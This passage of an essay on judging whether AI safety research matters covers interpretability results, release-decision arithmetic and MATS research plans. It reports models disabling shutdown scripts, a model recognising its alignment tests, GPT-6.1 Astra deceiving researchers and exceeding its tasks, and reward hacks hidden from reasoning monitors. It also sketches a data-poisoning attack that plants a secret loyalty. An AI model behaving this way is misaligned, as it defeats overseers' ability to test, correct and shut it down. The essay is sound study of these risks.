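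5. *Put a time limit on exploration.* A project may begin with curiosity and no task, but the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end of the period, the researchers look for a task that would validate what they found. If they can't find one, they move on, after at most one extension with its own time limit.

The team's study of a model that resisted being shut down is a good example of the fourth rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, it always complied. They stopped there, without using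 any tool that looks inside the model. (Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.)

The fifth rule leaves room for projects that start without a task. In one that the team supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The researchers thought the base model might already be able to do this but not do it at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model to determine when it should go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

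The team's rules tie the question "What finding would show that your research is irrelevant?" to an experiment, a simpler method to beat and a date, because people can otherwise answer it in a proposal and then forget it. Two weeks into the project, the imaginary team would have to show that its probe catches at least some hidden mistakes that a second model misses when reading the same transcripts. If the probe catches none, the team tries something else in week three instead of still defending the probe in month six on the grounds that deception is complicated.

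The third rule is incomplete because it covers only what a success would show. Researchers can learn a lot from a method's success on a task but little from its failure, as in the arithmetic above, where a success multiplied the odds by 15 and a failure reduced them by less than a third. To conclude that a method is irrelevant, researchers also have to ask whether a failure would change their minds. If it wouldn't, they need to choose a different task or decide in advance how many failures would be enough.

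Researchers who explore first may also choose a task that fits what they have already found, which makes the test easier to pass. They can limit this bias by predicting the result before they run the experiment, as the team recommends, and by using fresh data.

The time limit is the most debatable of the rules. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them earlier. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's usual helpful character. This led to measurable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes jailbreaks less effective. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind team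 replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. It adds that researchers can treat the limit as a check-in date and continue if there are signs of progress. It accepts that the field may miss some breakthroughs from undirected science because of deadlines, but thinks that many researchers give up too late rather than too early.

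### When the task drifts from the goal

Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

The team answers that researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxy by asking how it could differ from what they care about and what happens on other data. If it no longer tracks the North Star, they should change it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the team's general approach, objects that this doesn't explain how anybody would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. Scores can keep improving after that happens, and improving scores don't prompt people to look for problems.

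The history of sparse autoencoders supports the objection. Reconstruction error was a proxy, and capable people spent much of a year improving it before they learned how uninformative it was. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. The team found this out by measuring something it had not been optimising.

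As a safeguard, the imaginary team could keep a second set of transcripts, from a different model and a different kind of work, and test each new version of its probe on both sets without using the second to make improvements. If the score keeps rising on the first set but stays flat on the second, the proxy has probably drifted. This check would cover only today's models, because both sets could still differ in the same way from a future system that deceives on purpose. In some cases, the DeepMind team itself advises waiting for better proxies.

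The harmful-request task has a related weakness. An ordinary probe already scored 0.999 on the new data, so no other method could have done noticeably better. The task showed that autoencoders were worse, but it could hardly have confirmed the prediction that they were better. It would also be a poor way to compare future methods unless somebody made it harder.

### What the failure was a failure of

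The team couldn't tell from the failed experiment which of its assumptions was wrong, but it listed several possibilities. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it. The concepts may exist in the model while the autoencoders miss them or represent them badly, which better training could fix. Or the latents may represent accidental clues as neatly as the real signal, so using only a few latents gives no protection against those clues. The team guessed that several of these were true at once. In hindsight, it was also much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

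Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the conclusion, mostly because of the choice of task. He argued that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, an autoencoder could break activations down perfectly and still fail to help. He therefore took the results as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had never seen much reason to expect it to help.

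Another commenter pointed out that the team had started with a human concept and looked for it in the model, although autoencoders are attractive because they might find the model's own concepts. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case an autoencoder that found the model's version would score lower than a probe that had learned the benchmark's. The commenter suggested that predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a fairer test.

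A member of the team replied to Marks that the decision rested on all the evidence together, and that people want to detect harmful intent, so if a probe can detect it and an autoencoder can't, that counts against the autoencoder whatever the reason. This is a good argument about which tool to use now, but a weaker one about whether the idea could ever work, and the team was fairly careful to limit its claim to current use. The team said that telling a fundamental flaw from a fixable one is extremely hard, and cited a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that had already made substantial progress on two known faults.

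Marks also described a task he considered fairer, in which nobody can collect examples that separate the right reason for an answer from a wrong one. He had worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. His method let a person inspect the latents and switch off those related to gender, without the examples an ordinary gender probe would need, in which gender didn't predict profession. The same method might one day distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes.

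Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought hardly any other technique could even attempt them. Another commenter doubted that such problems would come up much in practice, since the effort put into interpretability could go toward collecting better data instead.

Marks did agree with the team that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The case for testing on today's tasks depends on this assumption, which isn't obviously true. A method might be useless until it is nearly complete, as half a bridge is. But somebody who believes this about autoencoders needs another way to measure progress, and reconstruction error has not been a good one.

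### Better scores without better understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and better scores, because the scores become the main goal. The team would reply that a proxy task can measure understanding. For example, Marks led an exercise in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Any correct prediction about how a model will respond to a change is also some evidence of understanding.

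Even the hidden-goal exercise was an imperfect measure, because investigators could succeed while learning very little about the model's internals. They had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, and the team notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

A newer tool shows how much results depend on the choice of task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with a written description. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The researchers trained the pair to reduce reconstruction error, as with the older autoencoders, but also judged it on a practical task. AI investigators that used it did better than the baselines at working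 out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the descriptions can include content that was not part of the model's reasoning, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations produced them. These are serious faults in an explanation. They are acceptable when an investigator checks each lead by other means, but not when a monitor automatically stops an agent because of a description. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, tools that read a model's activations didn't help to predict the effect of an edit, which is another reason not to treat success at auditing as general understanding. A higher score on a task supports a claim about the use that the task resembles, and a claim of safety relevance needs to specify that use anyway.

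### The neuron findings of late 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for building sparse autoencoders. He had helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He estimates that in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. If that is right, autoencoders were trying to separate jobs that were mostly separate already. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

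Other researchers have found much the same thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported from work at Anthropic that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

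By the DeepMind team's rules, none of these figures shows that neurons are useful for safety, just as low reconstruction error did not show that autoencoders were. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* is more relevant because Shone and Dunlap test neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it adds to the output, without labelled examples or further training. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

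Apart from steering, this is close to what the DeepMind team concluded about autoencoders, which were worse than trained probes at detecting a known problem but helped people look for unknown ones. The neuron findings therefore support the decision to stop refining autoencoders. They also add a reason for it, because autoencoders lose some of their remaining advantage if people can use neurons to look for unknown problems without extra training.

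The findings give less support to the team's other change of direction, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Cammarata thinks the outlook for such reverse-engineering may be far better than he had feared. But an explanation of a whole network could still be long even if its parts are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rises about twentyfold.

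The team also applied its autoencoders to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, whereas the neuron results concern the neurons inside a layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons and the team would still have been attempting something necessary and difficult with its autoencoders.

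Repeating the 2025 experiment on the same 3,850 prompts, with a probe that uses 20 neurons instead of 20 latents, could settle part of this. If the neuron probe matched the ordinary probe, the team's original prediction would look more plausible and its autoencoders would look worse. If it fell short as the latent probe did, that would support Marks's view that a few readable concepts would not generalise better, no matter how cleanly a tool separates them.

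## Alignment tests that bore on a decision

Poor results led Google DeepMind's team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, but that was a decision about research. The second of the four tests asks which decision a project would alter and who makes it. If the project is supposed to make AI safer, somebody eventually has to decide something about an AI system, such as whether to release it, what to let it do or how closely to watch it. Decision analysts measure what a result contributes to such a choice by its *value of information*:

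value of information = expected value of the best choice after seeing the result − expected value of the best choice without it.

An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term averages over every possible result because the result isn't known in advance. If the same choice is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the information has no value for the decision.

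### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 0.2 probability of being seriously misaligned. Releasing the model is worth +10 if it is sound and −100 if it isn't, in arbitrary units, and holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, the expected value of releasing it is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

so the company should hold it back.

Now suppose that a test catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. There are four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

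| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Misaligned | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The company should release the model if it passes and hold it back if it fails. This plan has an expected value of 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2. Without the test the company would get 0, so the test is worth 5.2 minus the cost of running it. A perfect test would be worth 8.

With these stakes, releasing the model is better than holding it back only if the probability of serious misalignment is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A company that starts at 20% would hold the model back without a test. A pass lowers the probability to 2.7%, which makes release the better choice, while a fail raises it to 69% and leaves the decision unchanged. A company that starts at 5% would release the model without a test, so only a fail can change its decision, and the same test is worth 3.55.

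An informative test can also have no value. If this one caught only 60% of misaligned models, a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 20% to 10%, which is still too high for a release. The test is useful to this company only if it catches more than 64% of misaligned models.

A test that every model passes leaves the probability at 20%, so it has no value. It can do harm if a manager takes the pass as good news and releases the model, which is a gamble with an expected value of −12.

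### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its tests

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A misaligned model that always recognised tests and behaved well in them would get the same score as an aligned model.

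Some of the tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes one that uses a series of emails meant to trick the model into blackmail. As the model read the emails, patterns in its internal activity that seemed to represent the scenario's artificiality became active. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model, covers the effects on both honeypots and longer conversations with an auditor.

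With the recognition suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time in scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it. The company in the example needs to know the probability that the model is seriously misaligned, which this rate doesn't measure.

In that example, the steering work would be worth the value of the repaired test minus that of the broken one. This would be 5.2 if steering restored the catch rate to 90%, and nothing if it restored the rate to only 60%. Steering only partly corrected the problem in Sonnet 4.5, and nobody knows the catch rate for serious misalignment, because measuring it would require a supply of models already known to be seriously misaligned.

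The finding gave Anthropic little reason to hold back Sonnet 4.5, and the company released it. Transformer reports that the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had also released, even when its recognition of being tested was suppressed.

The investigation could still have been valuable when it began, because the value of information depends on all the results that were possible at the time. If the rate had jumped to 60%, Anthropic might have delayed the release. But to show that the research bore on the release, Anthropic would have needed to write down a threshold beforehand, such as delaying the model at a rate of 20%. Outsiders can't tell from the 8% figure alone whether any result would have affected the decision.

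Anthropic also had other evidence about whether the model scored better because it recognized tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model improved even in tests it could not have told apart from ordinary use, and concludes that recognition was not the main reason for its better scores. Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, was more cautious and said it couldn't rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Evidence like Zvi's makes the steering result less valuable because it helps answer the same question without access to the model's internals.

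A clearer change came with Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For earlier models, the company had published results from tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. It chose not to report the full results for Haiku 4.5, according to a passage of the system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Like Sonnet, Haiku had often written that it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic no longer trusted the tests to represent behaviour in real situations.

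The decision and the people who made it are easy to identify here, but it is harder to say how much the steering work contributed to the decision. Haiku's transcripts included remarks that it was in a test, which anyone could read without examining the model's internals. But Anthropic also assumed that Haiku recognised the tests when it didn't mention them. The steering work supports that assumption, since it had led the company to conclude that recognition affects some of Sonnet's behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized".

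Withholding a misleading score prevents false reassurance but doesn't by itself make a model safer. Somebody still has to build a better test. According to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic accepted that its scenarios needed to be "more realistic". Anthropic notes in the abstract of its later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the alignment assessment includes evaluation awareness.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 and three other models in a simulated AI company, where each worked as a research assistant with opportunities to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also measured whether the models can distinguish a test from real use, and how readily they do so. Those measurements help a company decide how much weight to give a good score. The institute doesn't decide whether to release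 the models, so a claim that its work is relevant to safety also has to explain how the results reach somebody who does.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises an account in *The Wall Street Journal* that, during internal testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

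This case is much simpler than Sonnet 4.5. The company dropped its plan after the tests went badly, and gave the tests as its reason. It resembles the company in the example that starts at 5%, for which only a fail can change anything. The faults also mattered for the intended use. Gangwar notes that people expected the model to be especially good at handling tasks without human help, and a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous when unsupervised.

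OpenAI may also have had less to lose by holding the model back than some other company would have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. The calculation depends on how much a release would add to those. If it would add 2 instead of 10, releasing the model is worthwhile only when the probability of serious misalignment is below about 2%, so weaker evidence is enough to stop the release. A company with nothing else to sell and a rival ahead of it might have released the model despite the same test results.

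A researcher who designs tests for deception or for exceeding instructions can fairly cite this case. The case is weaker support for alignment research in general, because other agendas would have to show that their own results contributed to OpenAI's decision. It also doesn't establish how much harm the decision prevented. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If its developers had found and removed the cause of the faults, customers received a safer model about a month later than planned. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so the tests seem to affect more than one launch.

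What a company does after a failed test affects how much the next pass is worth. Suppose the company in the original example responds to each fail by making small changes and testing again. If the changes never fix a misaligned model, it still has a 10% chance of passing each time. With up to five attempts, and assuming the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Nearly every sound model will pass as well. The expected value of releasing whatever eventually passes is then

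0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.41 × 100 = −0.2,

so the company should ignore the test and hold the model back. That is a hypothetical, not an account of what OpenAI did. But it is a good reason for a company to keep some tests that its developers never use while they are fixing a model.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One common problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. A developer could penalise the model whenever it writes about a shortcut, but the model might then learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

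*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites an accident in support of this policy. In one training run, Google penalized shortcuts and unintentionally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of the training of any model that Google sells.

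| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better. As a rough illustration, suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that catches only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would miss about four times as many at the end as at the start.

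Google also looked at a comparable run done after it hid the reasoning from the part of training that assigns the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

The result supports a decision that Google had already made, so the analysis had value for that decision only if a different result would have changed it. Google might have reconsidered if the shortcuts had become rarer and the share of unmentioned ones had stayed the same, but it would be surprising if a company dropped a policy because of one accident in a small run.

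Google's figures could be more useful to a developer who hasn't decided whether to include a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training reward. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent on whether RL training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, even reports that including such a monitor can produce more capable and better aligned agents, as long as the optimization isn't too strong. Google's figures give a developer tempted by that result a reason to decide against including one.

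They also bear on how much a company should spend to prevent such accidents, which have happened elsewhere. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward in training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models: Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Another error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and the post argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing that one. An engineering manager might have to choose between spending a month on an automatic check for this fault and spending it on other work. She should skip the check if exposure does no damage, but she should probably build it if exposure can triple the share of hacks that a model doesn't mention. Google's result would help her decide, even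 though it didn't change Google's own policy.

A test result that arrives after a model's release can still affect later decisions. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. People who continue to use the model can still take the result into account when deciding how far to rely on reading its reasoning.

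### Changed or merely supported

To tell whether a result changed a decision, you need to know what the decision-maker planned to do before seeing it and what they would have done if the result had been different.

| Result | Plan beforehand | What happened | What might have changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in about 8% of tests when it doesn't recognise them | Release it | Anthropic released it | A much higher rate, though outsiders don't know how high |
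| Haiku 4.5 recognises the blackmail, murder and framing tests | Presumably to report the results in full, as before | Anthropic withheld the full results | This result did |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives researchers and exceeds its instructions | Release it in October | OpenAI shelved it | This result did |
| A penalty on written reasoning leads to more unmentioned hacks | Keep avoiding such penalties | Google kept its policy | Perhaps fewer hacks and no increase in unmentioned ones, in several large runs |

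The last column involves the most guesswork. After making a decision, an organisation can easily present all the evidence that agrees with it as the reason for it. The organisation also has more to gain from publishing a result that supports its policy than an embarrassing one. Outsiders have less to guess if the organisation writes down its threshold before the test.

Supporting evidence can still be useful if somebody is likely to reopen the question. For example, a team at Google may find next year that penalising the reasoning improves its scores and ask for an exception. The person who rules on that request might grant it if they didn't have the evidence from the accident. Anyone who claims the result is relevant should describe that decision, because "It confirms our approach" leaves out who might otherwise have abandoned the approach, and when.

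### Decisions that nobody can name yet

Researchers who do foundational work can reasonably object that they don't have the list of choices this calculation requires. A better account of how models represent their own situation might inform hundreds of decisions over the next twenty years, even if its author can't name one of them today. Steering supports this objection. Researchers who developed it before Sonnet 4.5 existed could hardly have predicted that Anthropic would use it in 2025 to find out whether its alignment tests still worked.

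Small chances of being useful can also add up. Suppose a finding has a 1% chance of making a good test possible in each of 50 later release decisions like the one in the example. Its expected value is 50 × 0.01 × 5.2 = 2.6, or half the value of a test that is ready for one model now. This finding would count as worthless if the second test required a particular decision with a date.

A researcher can name a type of decision and the kind of person who makes it without naming a company, model or date. Someone working on steering could have written this several years ago: "People who decide whether to release a model will need to know if it scores well only because it recognises the test. They can use the corrected score if we can suppress the recognition, but should give the score much less weight if we can't." This is specific enough for a critic to argue that models won't recognise tests,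 that suppressing the recognition will also distort the rest of their behaviour, or that the people in charge will release the model regardless.

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assesses how likely Claude Opus 4 was to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing", meaning that the company wasn't relying on it for any decision its safety policy required about Opus 4. It had determined that the model did not reach the level of ability in AI research at which the policy would depend on such a report. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for later models that do reach that level, and had both an internal team and METR, an outside evaluator, review it. We therefore know what type of decision the practice is for and who will make it. The results of the practice also matter, because if the reviewers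 find serious gaps, Anthropic can change how it gathers evidence before a decision depends on it.

A type of decision can be too broad to be informative. "Developers will have to make choices about deception" is true, but it would fit the imaginary team's probe, a philosophy paper on lying, and a survey of what users think of chatbots. The researcher can check whether a type is specific enough by describing two results the work might produce and what the decision-maker would do after each. If the actions are the same, or the researcher can't think of any, the type of decision adds nothing to the claim.

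Some foundational work aims to give people a new option instead of information about the options they have. Suppose somebody invents a training method that reliably turns any model into a sound one at a cost of 3. The company in the example can now retrain its model and release it for a value of 10 − 3 = 7. Before, its best choice without a test was worth 0. The method changes the decision, although nobody has learned anything about the original model. It also makes the alignment test nearly worthless. A company with both would release a model that passes and retrain one that fails, which is worth 5.2 + 0.26 × 7 = 7.02, only 0.02 more than retraining every model without testing it. So the value of one agenda can depend heavily on whether another succeeds, and anyone who names a decision in a claim of safety relevance should also state which other options the decision-maker is likely to have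 by then.

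## Research plans that must start from a threat model

The last of the four tests is whether someone who started from a threat and worked backwards would arrive at the project. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, has asked its participants much the same question for several years. It places newcomers with experienced mentors, recently about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time, and each participant writes a research plan partway through. Other people score these plans, whereas authors complete x-risk sheets for themselves. MATS has compared the scores with how participants did afterwards.

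### What the plan has to contain

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for that summer's cohort, asks for a plan of two to five pages and estimates that writing it takes five to eight hours. Participants first describe a plausible threat model involving AGI (artificial general intelligence), or a factor that adds to the risk. They then explain how the project might reduce that risk (its theory of change), list the main ways the project could fail, and justify choosing it. The rest of the plan covers the research itself and what might follow if it succeeds. The suggested reading includes Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper on x-risk sheets and Effective Thesis' guide to theories of change.

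Graders award up to 100 points:

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | How much the project could affect the threat, how feasible that is, and whether other people neglect the approach |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, its key assumptions, ways the project could fail or help somebody do harm, and clear reasoning |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific and achievable work, a timeline, and what happens to the timeline if the work fails |

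Graders consider possible harm, which the x-risk sheet also covers, but they don't ask who would decide anything differently because of the results. They ask whether the results will be enough to judge the project's success, but a project can meet all its goals and still not matter for safety. The points are added across the parts, so a plan that earned no points for its threat model could still score 80. The median score was 76 in the previous cohort, which had the same division of points.

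The plan's timing is a bigger problem. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, the ten-week research phase began on 17 June and the plan was due on 19 July. The plan starts from a threat model, but by the due date participants had usually been working on their projects for a month. Someone who has spent a month building a deception probe will probably choose a threat model that justifies it. MATS could learn more by collecting the threat model in the first week, before participants have work they want to justify.

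The plan also has two purposes that can conflict. MATS wants participants to evaluate their projects critically, but it also wants them to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully", and it modelled the assignment on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research. A participant who works backwards from the threat may discover that a different project would do more about it, and a plan that reports this would be a poor grant application even though the evaluation was excellent.

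In summer 2023, one MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the research plans and gave them an average score of 74. Participants lost the most points on the threat model and the theory of change. Some neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't intend to stay for the programme's extension, and some mentors told participants to put their research first. For the following winter, MATS redesigned the plan around the grant application and had ten alumni grade it. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other parts. MATS considered grades, mentors' endorsements and outside funding when deciding who could stay on. Of the 42 participants who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension, 30 received grants. By summer 2024, MATS was telling participants in its instructions that their mentor's assessment would remain the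 main criterion.

### One threat worked backwards

MATS lists identifying threat models and backchaining among the skills it teaches. Here is an invented example of a plan that starts from the threat.

1. *Harm.* An employee of an AI company gives its next model a secret loyalty to himself. A year later, agents that run on the model maintain software for banks and power companies, and they follow his instructions over their owners'.
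2. *Conditions.* He has to get altered examples into the training data, and the model has to learn the loyalty from them. The loyalty has to stay hidden during testing. Customers then have to give the model enough access to do damage. Removing any of these conditions would prevent the harm.
3. *Missing safeguard.* A second person must approve changes to the company's own data, but the company also buys text from suppliers, and nobody approves that document by document. A filter reads each document separately. It would miss a loyalty spread over thousands of documents that look harmless individually. Testers may miss it too, because they don't know which instruction sets it off. What the company lacks is a check on what documents do in combination.
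4. *Research question.* Can the company detect a planted loyalty by training small models on separate portions of the data and comparing how they behave, at a price it would pay?
5. *First experiment.* One team prepares 20 small datasets and plants a harmless quirk, such as a preference for a fictional airline, in ten of them. A second team, which doesn't know which ten or what the quirk is, searches all 20 with the document filter and then with the small models.

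If the small models find no more of the ten than the filter does, the team drops the idea. If they find several more and raise few false alarms, the company's head of data has a reason to pay for a larger trial. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes contests in which the attacking team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in deployment. Such a contest would make a good second round, because the attackers could adapt to the method.

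Someone who started with the method is most likely to skip the third step. Suppose the company bought no outside text and let any employee change the training data without anyone else's approval. The best response would then be to require a second person's approval, a rule an engineer could put in place in an afternoon without any research. If a plan lists only the threat and the proposed project, a grader can't see that this simpler response would be better.

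Theories of change often end with the threat instead of starting from it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives a one-sentence theory of change for that agenda: by applying their skills to concrete problems, researchers can rapidly develop tools, such as probes, that help with issues like hidden goals. The sentence begins with skills that researchers already have and mentions the danger last. That's fine for a catalogue entry, but someone grading a research plan should want to know how a hidden goal would get past the existing safeguards and why a probe is the best thing to add.

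### Do better plans go with better research?

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan scores from three later cohorts with mentors' ratings and with publications after the programme. SRP stands for Scholar Research Plan and FRP for Final Research Plan, the name used from the ninth cohort. The comparison uses rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

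| Cohort | Correlation with mentor rating | Chance that the better plan goes with the better rating | Correlation with having a publication | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (72 participants) | 0.23 | 58% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 (98) | 0.11 | 54% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 (86) | 0.06 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The percentages are rough conversions that do not appear in the analysis. They assume bell-shaped scores and apply to two participants picked at random, so guessing would give 50%. The publication figures cover a few more people than the mentor ratings do. MATS calls the correlations with publications modest but generally positive, which overstates six values between −0.04 and 0.08.

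MATS evidently produced the analysis itself. The overview (MATS, 2026) is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author, but it was written to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. It draws on applicants' records, mentor evaluations and reviews of the plans, and it also discusses an internal memo. Some caution about the details is warranted because this is an organisation's unsigned assessment of its own procedures. However, the result is unflattering to an exercise that MATS had run for years.

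The correlation with mentor ratings fell from one cohort to the next, although the ninth cohort's rubric was the most ambitious. The drop may well be chance, because with samples of this size each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The average across the three cohorts is about 0.13. The cohorts used different rubrics, and none of them is the summer 2024 cohort, so the figures don't directly test the rubric above.

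MATS concluded that it shouldn't use plan scores as a substitute for mentors' judgement of a participant, but that the plans were worth keeping because they force people to think. That seems right. Working backwards from a threat can still be useful even if the scores are not a good measure of the participant.

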